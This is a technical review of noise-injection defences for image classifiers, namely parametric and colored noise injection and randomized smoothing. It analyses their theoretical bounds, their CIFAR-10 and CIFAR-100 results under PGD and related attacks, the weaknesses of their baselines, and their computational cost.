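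For attacks that can change each coordinate only by a limited amount, Awasthi and colleagues divide the Euclidean radius by the greatest length that a change of at most 1 per coordinate can have after the projection. With n coordinates and a subspace of k dimensions, this length lies between √k and √n. In the best case, the radius for one channel would therefore shrink by a factor of 14 instead of 32. Computing the exact length is intractable, so they designed a fast algorithm that calculates a guaranteed upper bound.

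The certificates, however, cover limited changes to each coefficient of the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of wave patterns, rather than to each pixel. Brightening every pixel in a channel by 8/255 changes only one coefficient, but by 32 times that amount. The certificates therefore do not carry over to the usual attack at 8/255.

### A bound for a single noisy pass

Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*, study the noisy network itself, with no vote. They add Gaussian noise to the values at one layer, and their result needs three things:

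- the noise has the same covariance matrix Σ for every input;
- there is some noise in every direction, so the smallest eigenvalue s of Σ is above zero;
- the values at that layer move by at most a known Euclidean distance Δ when an attacker changes the input.

The distributions of the network's answers with and without the attack then differ by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most

D = Δ² / (2s)

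The layers after the noise don't matter, because no further processing can make two distributions easier to tell apart. From D they bound the extra error that an attack can cause:

error under attack − clean error ≤ 1 − e^(−D) · E[e^(−H)]

H is the entropy of the network's answers for an image. It is zero if every draw of the noise gives the same answer and largest if all classes are equally likely. More noise reduces D but tends to raise H, so the bound contains the same trade-off as the experiments.

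The bound is weak in practice. With noise of σ = 0.24 on the input and an attack at 8/255, D is about 26 and the right-hand side is almost 1, so the bound allows the attack to succeed every time. For an attack of length 0.31 on an image whose noisy answers split 90–10, the bound allows 68 percentage points of extra error, while the calculation by Cohen and colleagues allows 40. Even when D is zero, the bound allows 28 points, because Pinot, Meunier and colleagues derive it from the chance that two independent noisy answers differ, and such answers can differ without any attack.

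Default PNI does not meet the conditions. The first convolution in ResNet-20 has 432 weights but produces 16,384 values, because it uses the same weights at every position in the image. Noise on 432 weights cannot perturb 16,384 values in every direction, so s is zero and D is infinite. The covariance of the noise in the layer's output also changes with the image. Adding PNI's noise to the activations instead fixes the first problem, but the strength of the noise still depends on the spread of the activations, and nothing in the training limits Δ as PixelDP does.

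Colored noise has a weaker worst-case guarantee than independent noise with the same total variance, but it can give a smaller D for some attacks. Suppose that the covariance matrix from the three-weight example above described noise on three activations. Its eigenvalues are 0.10, 0.01 and 0.01, so s is 0.01. Independent noise with the same total variance, spread equally, has a variance of 0.04 in every direction, so D is four times smaller. But before Pinot, Meunier and colleagues take the worst case, their proof contains the expression ½ · vᵀΣ⁻¹v, where v is the shift that the attack causes. If v lies along the shared pattern, colored noise gives a D that is 2.5 times smaller than equal independent noise does. Correlated noise therefore has an advantage when attacks have to move the activations in the noisiest directions, but no theorem guarantees that training CNI brings this about.

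Pinot, Meunier and colleagues also tested a WideResNet-28-10 with noise added to the image and no adversarial training. They attacked it with PGD-20 at close to 8/255, averaging 80 gradients per step. The noisy network kept 58.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 45.6% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. However, the attack was probably too weak for the comparison to mean much, since an undefended network kept 38.4% under PGD-20, whereas PGD reduced the undefended ResNet-20 of Rakin and colleagues to 0%. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues expect that averaging many more gradients would reduce the noisy network's advantage.

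### Does training with noise help the vote?

A noisy image is much further from the original than an adversarial one. At σ = 0.24, the noise on a CIFAR image typically has a length of 13, compared with 1.74 for the attack. Cohen and colleagues therefore train the base classifier on noisy images, as Liu and colleagues did for random self-ensemble.

Whether training with noise helps depends on the data. Pal and Sulam (2023), in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, prove for two classes that one can expect no benefit without stronger assumptions about the data distribution, and they describe distributions for which it does help. According to *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (2020), training with noise also shrinks the set of functions that can fit the training data. This can lower accuracy on test images, although it brings test accuracy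 closer to training accuracy.

Nemcovsky and colleagues argue that training under noise minimises the error of the smoothed classifier. Their derivation, in the version of March 2020, relies on the false claim that the smoothed classifier's error is at most the average error of the noisy passes. If the true class wins 40% of the passes for an image and a rival wins 60%, the smoothed classifier is always wrong, so its error is 1, but the average noisy error is 0.6. The mistake occurs where they replace the maximum of an average with the average of a maximum. The second is never smaller than the first, but the term has a minus sign, so the replacement can lower what should be an upper bound.

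A factor of two repairs the inequality. If the vote is wrong, some rival won at least as many passes as the true class, so at least half of the passes were wrong. Therefore

smoothed error ≤ 2 × average noisy error

This holds for noise in any layer and for any fixed set of adversarial examples, provided that the vote uses the same noise. Training that lowers the noisy error thus lowers an upper bound on the smoothed error, but not necessarily the smoothed error itself. For example, suppose two networks classify the same two images. The first is right on 60% of passes for each image, so its noisy error is 0.4 and its smoothed error is 0. The second is right on every pass for one image and on 40% of passes for the other, so its noisy error is lower, at 0.3, but its smoothed error is higher, at 0.5.

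The ceiling on a vote's error, which is twice the noisy error, is also too high to be useful under attack. PNI's clean accuracy on ResNet-20 is 84.89%, so its noisy error is 15.11% and a vote over the same noise would be wrong on at most 30.22% of clean images. Under PGD-7 the noisy error is 54.06%, which puts the ceiling above 100%.

### Can a random classifier beat every deterministic one?

Choosing at random can help a defender who has only a few networks. Suppose an attacker can fool either of two networks on an image, but needs a different change for each. Either network alone is always wrong under attack. If the defender picks one at random after the attacker has chosen a change, the answer is right half the time.

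*Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) models attack and defence as a game and proves that for any deterministic classifier, some randomised classifier does better. It reports 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a PGD attack adapted to its randomised defence, compared with 42% for adversarial training.

The result depends on the assumptions about the classes and the attacker. If there are two classes and the attacker picks the worst change within a fixed radius, then for any noisy classifier, some deterministic classifier is at least as accurate under attack. Let h(x) be the fraction of noisy passes that classify image x as class 1. For each threshold t between 0 and 1, define a deterministic classifier that outputs class 1 if h(x) is above t. For an image from the other class, the attacker pushes h as high as possible, say to 0.7. The noisy network is then wrong 70% of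 the time, and so are 70% of the threshold classifiers. For an image from class 1, the attacker pushes h as low as possible, and the same argument applies. The noisy network's error under attack is therefore the average error of the threshold classifiers, so at least one of them does no worse than the noisy network.

This argument does not extend directly to ten classes, and the best threshold need not be one half, which corresponds to a majority vote. Estimating h also takes many passes, whereas the noisy network makes one. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) presents a more general way to remove the randomness from classifiers that add noise to their input, while keeping their performance. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues compare random and deterministic classifiers in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (2023).

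### The gap at 8/255

None of these theorems establishes how accurate a PNI or CNI network is when it makes a single pass with noisy weights and an attacker can change every pixel value by 8/255. On ResNet-20 under PGD-7, PNI's advantage over adversarial training alone was 6.8 points. No proof shows whether any of that advantage would remain against the best possible attack, so the only evidence comes from experiments.

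## White-box experiments by the methods' authors

Rakin et al. and Zheltonozhskii et al. tested their defences mainly with PGD at a radius of 8/255. In the main tests, the attack took the same number of steps as in training (seven for ResNet-20 and ten for WideResNet-28-4), so each network faced an attack it had already trained against. Neither group reports averaging gradients over several noise draws in these tests. Both found that accuracy fell when the attack took more steps. All figures below are for networks with the noise switched on.

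### Where PNI puts the noise

Rakin and colleagues trained seven ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, all with adversarial training, and varied the location of the noise. They report averages over five trials.

| Location of the noise | Clean accuracy | Under PGD-7 | Under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (adversarial training only) | 83.84% | 39.14% | 46.55% |
| Weights | 84.89% | 45.94% | 54.48% |
| Input image | 85.10% | 43.25% | 50.78% |
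| Layer outputs | 85.22% | 43.83% | 51.41% |
| Layer inputs | 84.66% | 43.63% | 51.26% |
| Weights and layer outputs | 85.12% | 43.57% | 51.15% |
| Weights and layer inputs | 84.33% | 43.80% | 51.14% |

Every network with injected noise was more accurate on both clean and attacked images than the network trained with plain adversarial training. Noise on the input image alone raised accuracy under PGD-7 by 4.1 points, compared with 6.8 points for weight noise.

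Rakin and colleagues think weight noise leads because every connection gets its own noise. They compare it with DropConnect, a variant of dropout that switches off single connections instead of whole units.

The comparison doesn't apply well to a convolutional network, which reuses the same weights at every position in the image. Noise on these shared weights can't vary independently at each position, as noise on the outputs can. The first five layers of ResNet-20, where training kept most of the weight noise, have 9,648 weights but produce 81,920 output values per image.

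The networks with noise in two places are also hard to explain this way. Training could have reduced their activation coefficients to zero and matched the 45.94% of weight noise, but they did only about as well as networks with activation noise alone. Perhaps training reached a worse solution when there were more noise coefficients to adjust.

*Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), an independent comparison, reports the opposite ranking. Adversarial training combined with RobustNet, a defence that adds noise of hand-tuned strength to the input and intermediate layers, did better than PNI on the weights in most cases. When the experimenters trained RobustNet's noise strength as PNI does, the noise usually shrank too far and the network became much less robust. Activation noise may therefore have lost in Rakin and colleagues' tests because training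 left it too weak, not because the weights are a better place for noise.

### Deeper and wider networks

Rakin and colleagues repeated the comparison between plain adversarial training and weight noise on six more networks. The wide versions of ResNet-20 have 1.5, 2 or 4 times as many channels in every layer.

| Network | Parameters | Clean, plain | Clean, PNI | PGD-7, plain | PGD-7, PNI | Gain under PGD-7 |
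|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 0.27 million | 83.8% | 84.9% | 39.1% | 45.9% | 6.8 |
| ResNet-32 | 0.46 million | 85.6% | 85.9% | 42.1% | 43.5% | 1.4 |
| ResNet-44 | 0.66 million | 85.9% | 84.7% | 40.8% | 48.5% | 7.7 |
| ResNet-56 | 0.85 million | 86.5% | 86.8% | 40.1% | 46.3% | 6.2 |
| ResNet-20, 1.5× width | 0.61 million | 85.8% | 86.0% | 42.0% | 46.7% | 4.7 |
| ResNet-20, 2× width | 1.07 million | 86.3% | 86.2% | 43.1% | 46.1% | 3.0 |
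| ResNet-20, 4× width | 4.29 million | 87.5% | 87.7% | 46.1% | 49.1% | 3.0 |

PNI was ahead under attack on all seven networks, but its gain showed no consistent trend with depth. The gain was 1.4 points on ResNet-32 and 7.7 on ResNet-44, and PNI did worse on ResNet-32 than on the smaller ResNet-20.

The standard deviations that Rakin and colleagues report for PNI under PGD-7 are at most 0.3 points, far too small to explain such jumps. However, they appear to come from testing one trained network five times, so they don't measure how much results vary between training runs. With only one network of each size, an effect of depth can't be distinguished from this variation.

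The gain from PNI varied more regularly with width. It fell from 6.8 points to 3.0 as the network widened, so noise helped least where adversarial training already worked best. But plain training needed 16 times as many parameters to match the accuracy of PNI on the original ResNet-20. Rakin and colleagues conclude that PNI also improves clean accuracy. It did so on five of the seven networks, but lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 points on ResNet-44.

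They also compared their widest network with two earlier noise defences. Under PGD, PNI reached 49.1% accuracy, random self-ensemble 40% and PixelDP 25%, each on a different kind of network. Most of PNI's lead probably comes from adversarial training, which neither earlier defence used and which reached 46.1% without noise on the same network as PNI.

### Distances under the C&W attack

For the C&W attack, Rakin and colleagues report the average Euclidean length of the input change that fooled the network. On the widest ResNet-20, this average was 1.97 both with and without PNI. On ResNet-18, which has 11.2 million parameters, PNI raised it from 2.39 to 2.63. For an undefended network of either kind, the average was 0.12.

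They infer that PNI works better on networks with spare capacity. But the gain shrank as capacity grew in the width series, which is evidence against this.

The attack was also short, with ten gradient steps in each of nine search rounds, and a short search tends to find longer changes than necessary. *MMA Training* (2018), a paper on another form of adversarial training, also reports C&W distances. Its undefended CIFAR-10 network had an average distance of 0.09, close to the figure of Rakin and colleagues. Its networks trained against changes of limited Euclidean length averaged between 0.79 and 1.19. Rakin and colleagues measured distances about twice as long, although their networks were trained against a per-pixel limit instead. Part of the gap may come from how each group counted images that the network misclassified anyway. Even so, the attack on PNI probably found changes much longer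 than the smallest that would have succeeded, so the difference of 0.24 on ResNet-18 is weak evidence of robustness.

### CNI on ResNet-20

Zheltonozhskii and colleagues reran PNI and compared it with colored noise, averaging over ten runs. They took the figures for plain adversarial training from the PNI experiments.

| Method | Location of the noise | Clean accuracy | Under PGD-7 |
|---|---|---|---|
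| Adversarial training | None | 83.84% | 39.14% |
| PNI | Weights | 82.84% | 46.11% |
| CNI | Weights | 78.48% | 48.84% |
| CNI | Layer outputs | 83.41% | 45.47% |
| CNI | Weights and layer outputs | 77.07% | 46.07% |

They reproduced PNI's accuracy under PGD-7 to within 0.2 points, but not its improvement in clean accuracy. On clean images, their PNI network was two points less accurate than Rakin and colleagues' network and one point less accurate than a network with plain adversarial training.

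Colored noise on the weights added 2.7 points under attack and cost 4.4 points on clean images. If an attacker manipulates a fraction p of all images, CNI classifies more images correctly than PNI only when

p · 2.73 > (1 − p) · 4.36

This requires p to be above about 61%. On these figures, PNI would be the better choice for a classifier that mostly receives ordinary images.

Defenders can also trade clean accuracy for robust accuracy without adding noise. In *MMA Training*, raising the radius of the training attack from 8/255 to 12/255 increased accuracy against attacks of radius 8/255 from 46.5% to 48.3% but reduced clean accuracy from 85.1% to 77.9%. CNI lost less clean accuracy for each point of robust accuracy gained, though on a different network. Zheltonozhskii and colleagues did not compare ResNet-20 networks with equal clean accuracy, which a fair test of correlated noise would require.

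Colored noise on the layer outputs reduced accuracy on clean images much less. Clean accuracy was 83.41%, and accuracy under attack was 45.47%, compared with 43.83% for independent noise on the layer outputs in Rakin and colleagues' experiments. Adding colored noise to both the weights and the layer outputs lowered accuracy by 2.8 points compared with adding it to the weights alone. A similar combination also lowered accuracy in PNI.

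### How much correlation to use

Zheltonozhskii and colleagues varied the noise rank r from 0 to 10 on ResNet-20 and averaged 50 runs at each rank. Accuracy under PGD-7 rose when they introduced correlation and fell when the rank became too high. Average accuracy stayed between 45% and 50% at every rank.

They suspect that a high rank gives the network too many parameters. This is plausible, since at r = 10 the matrices V contain about 2.7 million trained values for a network with 270,000 weights. But the total amount of noise can also change with the rank, so the decline may come from too much noise. They plotted only accuracy under attack, so it is unclear whether a rank of 1 or 2 would have kept more of the clean accuracy.

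Preble and colleagues found that, with the total variance of the noise held fixed, how much correlation helps depends on the layer. They trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, without adversarial training. For each kind of noise, they trained ten networks from different starting weights. The table gives accuracy under AutoPGD, the PGD variant with an automatic step size, at a radius of 0.10 (about 25/255).

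| Noise on the activations | First convolutional layer | Second convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 49% | 54% |
| Independent, unequal variances | 56% | 37% |
| Independent, equal variances | 50% | 26% |

Compared with unequal variances alone, correlation added 17 points in the second layer but subtracted seven in the first. This supports the idea that the shape of the noise matters apart from its strength, but it gives no reason to expect correlation to help in every layer. CNI colors the noise in every layer where it injects noise.

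### Larger networks and rival defences

On WideResNet-28-4, Zheltonozhskii and colleagues compared CNI with PNI and several noise-free variants of adversarial training. MMA (max-margin adversarial training) and IAAT both adapt the size of the training attack to each image, and MMA also tries to increase the smallest change to an image that would fool the network. TRADES splits the training loss into one term for accuracy and another for robustness. MART gives extra weight to training images that the network misclassifies. The results for IAAT, TRADES and MART, however, come from WideResNet-34-10, which has roughly eight times as many weights.

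| Method | Network | Clean accuracy | Reported accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | WideResNet-28-4 | 86.08% | 38.58% |
| PNI | WideResNet-28-4 | 84.63% | 53.34% |
| MMA | WideResNet-28-4 | 86.24% | 54.86% |
| CNI | WideResNet-28-4 | 84.42% | 55.76% |
| IAAT | WideResNet-34-10 | 91.3% | 48.53% |
| TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 56.5% |
| MART | WideResNet-34-10 | 83.62% | 57.3% |

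CNI beat PNI by 2.4 points and lost only 0.2 points of clean accuracy, a much better trade-off than on ResNet-20. It came within 0.7 points of TRADES and 1.5 points of MART while using a far smaller network.

On CIFAR-100, CNI had 25.03% accuracy under PGD-10, compared with 23.67% for PNI and 16.71% for plain adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was 53.65%, 0.4 points below PNI and three points below plain adversarial training. Two methods on the larger network were more accurate on both attacked and clean images. IAAT had 26.17% accuracy under attack and 68.1% on clean images. L2L, in which a second network learns to produce the training attacks, had 31.03% and 60.95%.

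Across these three comparisons, CNI gained 2.7, 2.4 and 1.4 points over PNI under attack. The consistent direction is better evidence than the reported standard deviations, which seem to leave out variation between training runs. For plain adversarial training on WideResNet-28-4, the reported clean accuracy is 86.08% with a standard deviation of 0.00, and ten separately trained networks would be very unlikely to agree that closely. The MMA figure does include retraining. It averages two networks, trained with the same method from different random starts, that scored 53.70% and 56.02%. This difference of 2.3 points is about as large as CNI's lead over PNI.

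Another reason CNI's 0.9-point lead over MMA means little is that the attacks differed. CNI faced PGD-10, whereas the MMA figure matches the average for two networks in *MMA Training*, which counts an image as correctly classified only if ten separate 100-step attacks all fail. Under that harsher test, the published TRADES network scored 52.92% instead of 56.5%, so MMA would probably have scored higher than CNI under PGD-10.

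However, the 54.86% figure overstates MMA's robustness. The two networks fell to 46.31% and 47.12% once the experimenters added examples crafted against other models. Both networks came from an early version of the method, and the version the paper recommends reached only 48% to 50% under the white-box attacks.

### Were the baselines strong enough?

The baseline of 38.58% for plain adversarial training on WideResNet-28-4 is suspiciously low. It is below the 39.14% that Rakin and colleagues measured on ResNet-20, a network about a twentieth of the size, and well below their 46.1% on the widest ResNet-20. The best check is *MMA Training*, which reports results for plain adversarial training at 8/255 on the same WideResNet-28-4. That network was 46.49% accurate under the ten 100-step attacks and would have been at least as accurate under a typical PGD-10 attack. Against that baseline, PNI's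 lead shrinks from 14.8 points to at most 6.9, and CNI's from 17.2 to at most 9.3.

One possible cause is the choice of when to stop training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that accuracy under attack peaks shortly after the first cut in the learning rate and then declines, even as the training loss keeps falling, which they call robust overfitting. With plain adversarial training on WideResNet-28-10, accuracy under PGD-10 peaked at 56.8% and ended at 48.6%. Zheltonozhskii and colleagues chose the version of each network with the highest accuracy on clean validation images, which does not protect against this decline.

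Stopping training early was enough to erase the advantage of TRADES over plain adversarial training. Under the attack used in the TRADES paper, Rice and colleagues measured a peak accuracy of 57.7% for plain adversarial training, slightly above the best published TRADES result. They picked the best version of each model using the test images, which slightly inflates the peak figures. But on a pre-activation ResNet-18, picking with 1,000 separate validation images led to almost the same choice and gave 53.1% under PGD-10.

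PNI's 53.34% on WideResNet-28-4 is almost identical to that figure. CNI's 55.76% is 2.7 points above the baseline, on a network with about half as many weights. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but it suggests that CNI has a small advantage over a well-trained baseline and that PNI has hardly any apart from its smaller network.

The CIFAR-100 baseline of 16.71% is also weak. Rice and colleagues obtained 28.1% at the peak and 21.4% at the end of training, again with plain adversarial training and a radius of 8/255. The networks differ, but both figures are well above the baseline, and the peak is three points above CNI.

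Robust overfitting may also explain why, in the PNI experiments without noise, accuracy under PGD-7 fell from 42.1% on ResNet-32 to 40.1% on ResNet-56, although larger networks usually do better. If the deeper networks had overfitted, part of PNI's gain of six to eight points on ResNet-44 and ResNet-56 could come from noise acting as an ordinary remedy for overfitting. Rice and colleagues tried several such remedies, including penalties on large weights and two ways of altering the training images, and none improved significantly on early stopping. They did not test noise on the weights. Neither Rakin and colleagues nor Zheltonozhskii and colleagues compared their methods with a baseline stopped at its most robust point.

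## Adding input smoothing, and what it costs

A PNI or CNI network normally predicts from a single noisy pass. Nemcovsky and colleagues instead run the trained network M times and combine the results into one prediction. On each run, they add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of the image and draw fresh noise for the weights. This makes the network a smoothed classifier, although part of its randomness comes from inside the network. They measure the benefit as accuracy under PGD at 8/255, a radius far larger than a certificate could cover.

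### How the passes become one answer

Nemcovsky and colleagues compare three ways to combine the passes:

- a majority vote, in which each pass votes for its most probable class;
- a weighted vote, in which each pass ranks the classes and gives each one points according to its rank;
- averaged probabilities, in which the class with the highest mean probability wins.

Suppose there are two classes and each pass gets an image right with probability 0.6, independently of the others. A vote of nine passes is right if at least five of them are, which has probability

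Σ C(9, j) · 0.6ʲ · 0.4⁹⁻ʲ ≈ 0.73, summed over j = 5 to 9

If each pass is right with probability only 0.4, the vote is right just 27% of the time. Voting strengthens whichever answer the network already favours. The effect grows with M, but slowly for images near a tie:

| Passes (M) | Each pass right 60% of the time | 52% | 48% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 52% | 48% | 40% |
| 9 | 73% | 55% | 45% | 27% |
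| 65 | 95% | 63% | 37% | 5% |
| 513 | nearly 100% | 82% | 18% | nearly 0% |

If half the images were classified correctly 60% of the time and the other half 40% of the time, voting would not improve overall accuracy, because its losses on one half would cancel its gains on the other. With ten classes, the correct class only needs more votes than any other class, so it can win with fewer than half the votes.

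Nemcovsky and colleagues tried ten values of M, doubling from 1 to 512. Several of the best results in their tables use 256 passes, which suggests that the gain had levelled off by then.

The rules can disagree when one pass is much more confident than the others. Suppose three passes assign probabilities of 0.01, 0.6 and 0.6 to the correct class. The majority vote picks the correct class by two to one, but the mean probability is 0.40, so averaging picks the wrong class. The weighted vote always agrees with the majority vote when there are two classes, but with more classes it can favour one that often comes second.

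The majority vote did slightly better than the other two rules. On one network, its accuracy under PGD-7 was 58.56%, compared with 58.47% for the weighted vote and 58.32% for averaged probabilities. Such differences are about one standard deviation, but Nemcovsky and colleagues found them across networks, attacks and numbers of steps, so they think the advantage is probably systematic. They suggest that attackers make better use of the extra information in the other two rules than the defender does.

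That explanation doesn't fit plain PGD, which computes its gradients from single passes and never uses the combination rule. A simpler possibility is that attacked images sometimes produce a few very confident mistakes, which a majority vote counts no more than low-confidence ones.

### How much averaging adds on ResNet-20

The CIFAR-10 results separate the effect of voting from the effect of the added input noise. All three rows use the same CNI network, with colored noise on the weights.

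| Prediction method | Input noise σ | Clean accuracy | Under PGD-7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 0 | 78.48% | 48.84% |
| Vote of 512 passes | 0 | 84.63% | 52.80% |
| Vote of 512 passes | 0.24 | 81.44% | 55.92% |

Voting over the weight noise alone raised accuracy under attack by 4.0 points, more than half of the total 7.1-point gain. It also raised clean accuracy by 6.2 points, to slightly more than the 83.84% of plain adversarial training. Low clean accuracy was CNI's main disadvantage compared with PNI in single passes, and voting removed this disadvantage. Voting might help PNI in the same way, but Nemcovsky and colleagues report no PNI result with voting under PGD on this network.

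Without input noise, voting over more passes raised clean accuracy and accuracy under attack by about the same proportion. Accuracy under attack was 62.2% of clean accuracy with one pass (48.84/78.48) and 62.4% with 512 passes (52.80/84.63), as one would expect if averaging out the weight noise simply made the classifier better.

Adding noise to the image raised accuracy under attack by another 3.1 points, lowered accuracy on clean images by 3.2 points and raised the ratio to 68.7%. The gain under attack may reflect real robustness, but input noise also disturbs the gradients that PGD uses, and a test with plain PGD can't separate the two effects.

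Nemcovsky and colleagues tried values of σ from 0 to 0.5 and found a single best value for each network, whichever combination rule they used. They don't describe using a separate set of attacked images to choose σ, so the best figures may be slightly too high, though probably by much less than the gains.

### Wider networks and CIFAR-100

The gains were smaller on WideResNet-34-10, where Nemcovsky and colleagues added smoothing to PNI instead of CNI. They took votes over 64 passes on CIFAR-10 and 16 on CIFAR-100. For one CIFAR-10 network, they replaced the usual adversarial training with TRADES.

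| Dataset | Method | Passes | Clean accuracy | Under PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 1 | 89.68% | 46.61% |
| CIFAR-10 | PNI | 1 | 89.26% | 52.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | PNI with smoothing | 64 | 89.27% | 54.73% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 1 | 84.92% | 56.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | PNI trained with TRADES, with smoothing | 64 | 85.71% | 56.82% |
| CIFAR-10 | MART | 1 | 83.62% | 57.3% |
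| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial training | 1 | 65.8% | 26.15% |
| CIFAR-100 | PNI | 1 | 61.72% | 27.33% |
| CIFAR-100 | PNI with smoothing | 16 | 66.30% | 29.68% |

On CIFAR-10, smoothing raised PNI's accuracy under attack by 1.8 points and left its clean accuracy unchanged. PNI combined with TRADES and smoothing beat TRADES alone by only 0.3 points under attack and 0.8 points on clean images, and it was half a point below MART under attack. TRADES and MART each need only one pass per image.

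The adversarial training baseline is weak here too. Rice and colleagues reached 56.8% on the similar WideResNet-28-10 by stopping plain adversarial training early, matching the best smoothed result in the table.

On CIFAR-100, smoothing improved PNI by 2.4 points under attack and 4.6 points on clean images. Accuracy under attack was 44% of clean accuracy before smoothing and 45% after, so most of the gain again looks like a general improvement in classification. Nemcovsky and colleagues say the result substantially outperforms earlier methods, but their comparison omits L2L. In the same month, Zheltonozhskii and colleagues, largely the same group, listed 31.03% accuracy under attack for L2L on the same kind of network, though its clean accuracy was about five points lower.

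In their journal article *Adversarial robustness via noise injection in smoothed models*, Nemcovsky, Zheltonozhskii and colleagues (2023) report the highest figure for a wide network, 60.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-10 at 8/255 with WideResNet-28-4. This is 4.5 points above the earlier result for single-pass CNI on that architecture. They say smoothing gives a significant boost "for a low number of iterations", a condition that affects how far the figure can be trusted.

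They also report 13.1% at a radius of 35/255, six points more than earlier methods. A classifier that always answers "ship" would score 10% on CIFAR-10 at any radius, so the smoothed network does about three points better than that classifier, and the earlier methods did worse than it.

### Attacks that average over the noise

A network trained to answer in a single pass may not be the best one for a vote, so Nemcovsky and colleagues also fine-tuned CNI against attacks that take the averaging into account. Their main attack is expectation PGD (EPGD), a form of the averaged-gradient attack. Before each step, the attacker runs the network on m noisy copies of the image and averages the class probabilities. If pᵢ is the probability of the correct class in copy i, the attacker tries to raise

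L = −log( (p₁ + … + pₘ) / m )

SmoothAdv is an earlier attack from *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019). Its formulas convert each noisy copy's class scores to probabilities, average those and take the logarithm. Nemcovsky and colleagues present the same form as their own in EPGD, and wrongly describe SmoothAdv as averaging the raw scores before converting the average to probabilities. The main remaining difference is that SmoothAdv limits the Euclidean length of the change, while EPGD limits the change to each pixel value.

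It is therefore unclear which attack Nemcovsky and colleagues tested under the name SmoothAdv. If they implemented the attack as they described it, its poor performance in their experiments is not evidence against the original SmoothAdv.

The order of the operations affects which noisy copies the attacker concentrates on. The gradient of L is a weighted average of the gradients for the individual copies:

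∇L = w₁ · ∇L₁ + … + wₘ · ∇Lₘ, with Lᵢ = −log pᵢ and wᵢ = pᵢ / (p₁ + … + pₘ)

If two copies assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the correct class, their gradients get weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so the attacker works mainly on the copy that still gives the right answer. Averaging the losses instead gives both gradients a weight of one half, so the attacker puts more effort into a copy that is already wrong. Salman and colleagues consider this difference crucial in practice, because Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter had averaged the losses and found the attack ineffective.

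Salman and colleagues used up to eight noisy copies of each input per step in training and up to 128 in testing. Using more than 128 barely strengthened the attack. Training with SmoothAdv raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 43% to 58% at a Euclidean radius of 0.5. Ordinary adversarial training of the base network gave noticeably worse certificates, even though the network resisted attacks well. Training for certificates therefore has to target the smoothed classifier, not just a single pass through the base network.

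### Fine-tuning for the vote

The benefit was less consistent for CNI. Nemcovsky and colleagues took the ResNet-20 they had already trained for 400 epochs and trained it for up to 200 more, using several methods. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with majority voting.

| Fine-tuning | Passes | Input noise σ | Clean accuracy | Under PGD-7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 0.24 | 81.44% | 55.92% |
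| EPGD, version with the best clean validation accuracy | 256 | 0.22 | 81.82% | 55.90% |
| EPGD, version with the worst clean validation accuracy | 256 | 0 | 83.05% | 57.31% |
| EPGD, version with the worst clean validation accuracy | 256 | 0.18 | 81.07% | 58.56% |
| Noise added to the training images | 256 | 0.37 | 81.25% | 55.23% |
| PGD with 56 steps | 512 | 0.11 | 77.28% | 60.54% |

The EPGD version with the best validation accuracy was no more robust than the original network. Nemcovsky and colleagues had expected this because they believe adversarial training already makes PGD examples resemble EPGD examples. They cite Kaur, Cohen and Lipton's finding that attacks on smoothed networks tend to make an image look like another class, which otherwise happens only with adversarially trained networks.

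They also tested the version with the worst validation accuracy, to get a network that differed from the original. Even without input noise, this version was more accurate than the original with input noise on both clean and attacked images. Adding noise raised accuracy by 1.3 points under attack and lowered it by 2.0 on clean images. Picking a network for its poor validation accuracy is unusual, and it is unclear whether another training run would produce the same advantage.

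Training with noise on the images did not help, although it is standard practice for certified smoothing. The best σ rose from 0.24 to 0.37 and accuracy under attack fell slightly. Nemcovsky and colleagues suggest that the Gaussian noise interferes with CNI's own noise. Input noise may also disturb the attacker's gradients less once a network has learned to tolerate it.

The network trained with 56 PGD steps was the most robust after voting. In a single pass it was significantly worse than the others on both clean and attacked images, which Nemcovsky and colleagues attribute to too strong a training attack. They give slightly different figures for its accuracy after voting: 60.54% at σ = 0.11, 60.06% at σ = 0.01 with a clean accuracy of 78.10%, and 60.4% elsewhere. The 11.7-point improvement they claim over the best existing method is the difference between the 60.54% and the 48.84% of their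 own single-pass CNI.

Since σ = 0.01 adds almost no noise to the image, nearly all the improvement must come from voting over the noise in the weights. The network performs poorly in one pass but well when 512 passes vote, so its answers must vary a lot between passes. The gradient from a single pass therefore gives little information about how to change the vote, which makes a test with single-draw gradients least informative for this network.

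### The computation

Voting greatly increases the computation needed for each prediction, and the 56-step network also takes much longer to train. In the table, k is the number of PGD steps, M is the number of passes in the defender's vote, and m is the number of noise draws the attacker averages at each step.

| Task | Computation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training on one batch | About k + 1 forward and backward passes | 8 for k = 7; 57 for k = 56 |
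| Classifying one image | M forward passes | 512 |
| Attacking one image with plain PGD | k gradients | 7 |
| Attacking one image with averaged gradients | k × m gradients | 3,584 for k = 7 and m = 512 |

Each training batch therefore takes about seven times as much computation with 56 steps as with seven. Nemcovsky and colleagues chose 56 to match EPGD, which also needs 56 gradients when it uses seven steps with eight draws. The first 400 epochs use only seven steps, so if the fine-tuning lasts the full 200 epochs, the whole training takes about 4.6 times as much computation as the original 400 epochs. They conclude that, given this extra computation, their averaged attacks are comparable to other known training attacks but not better.

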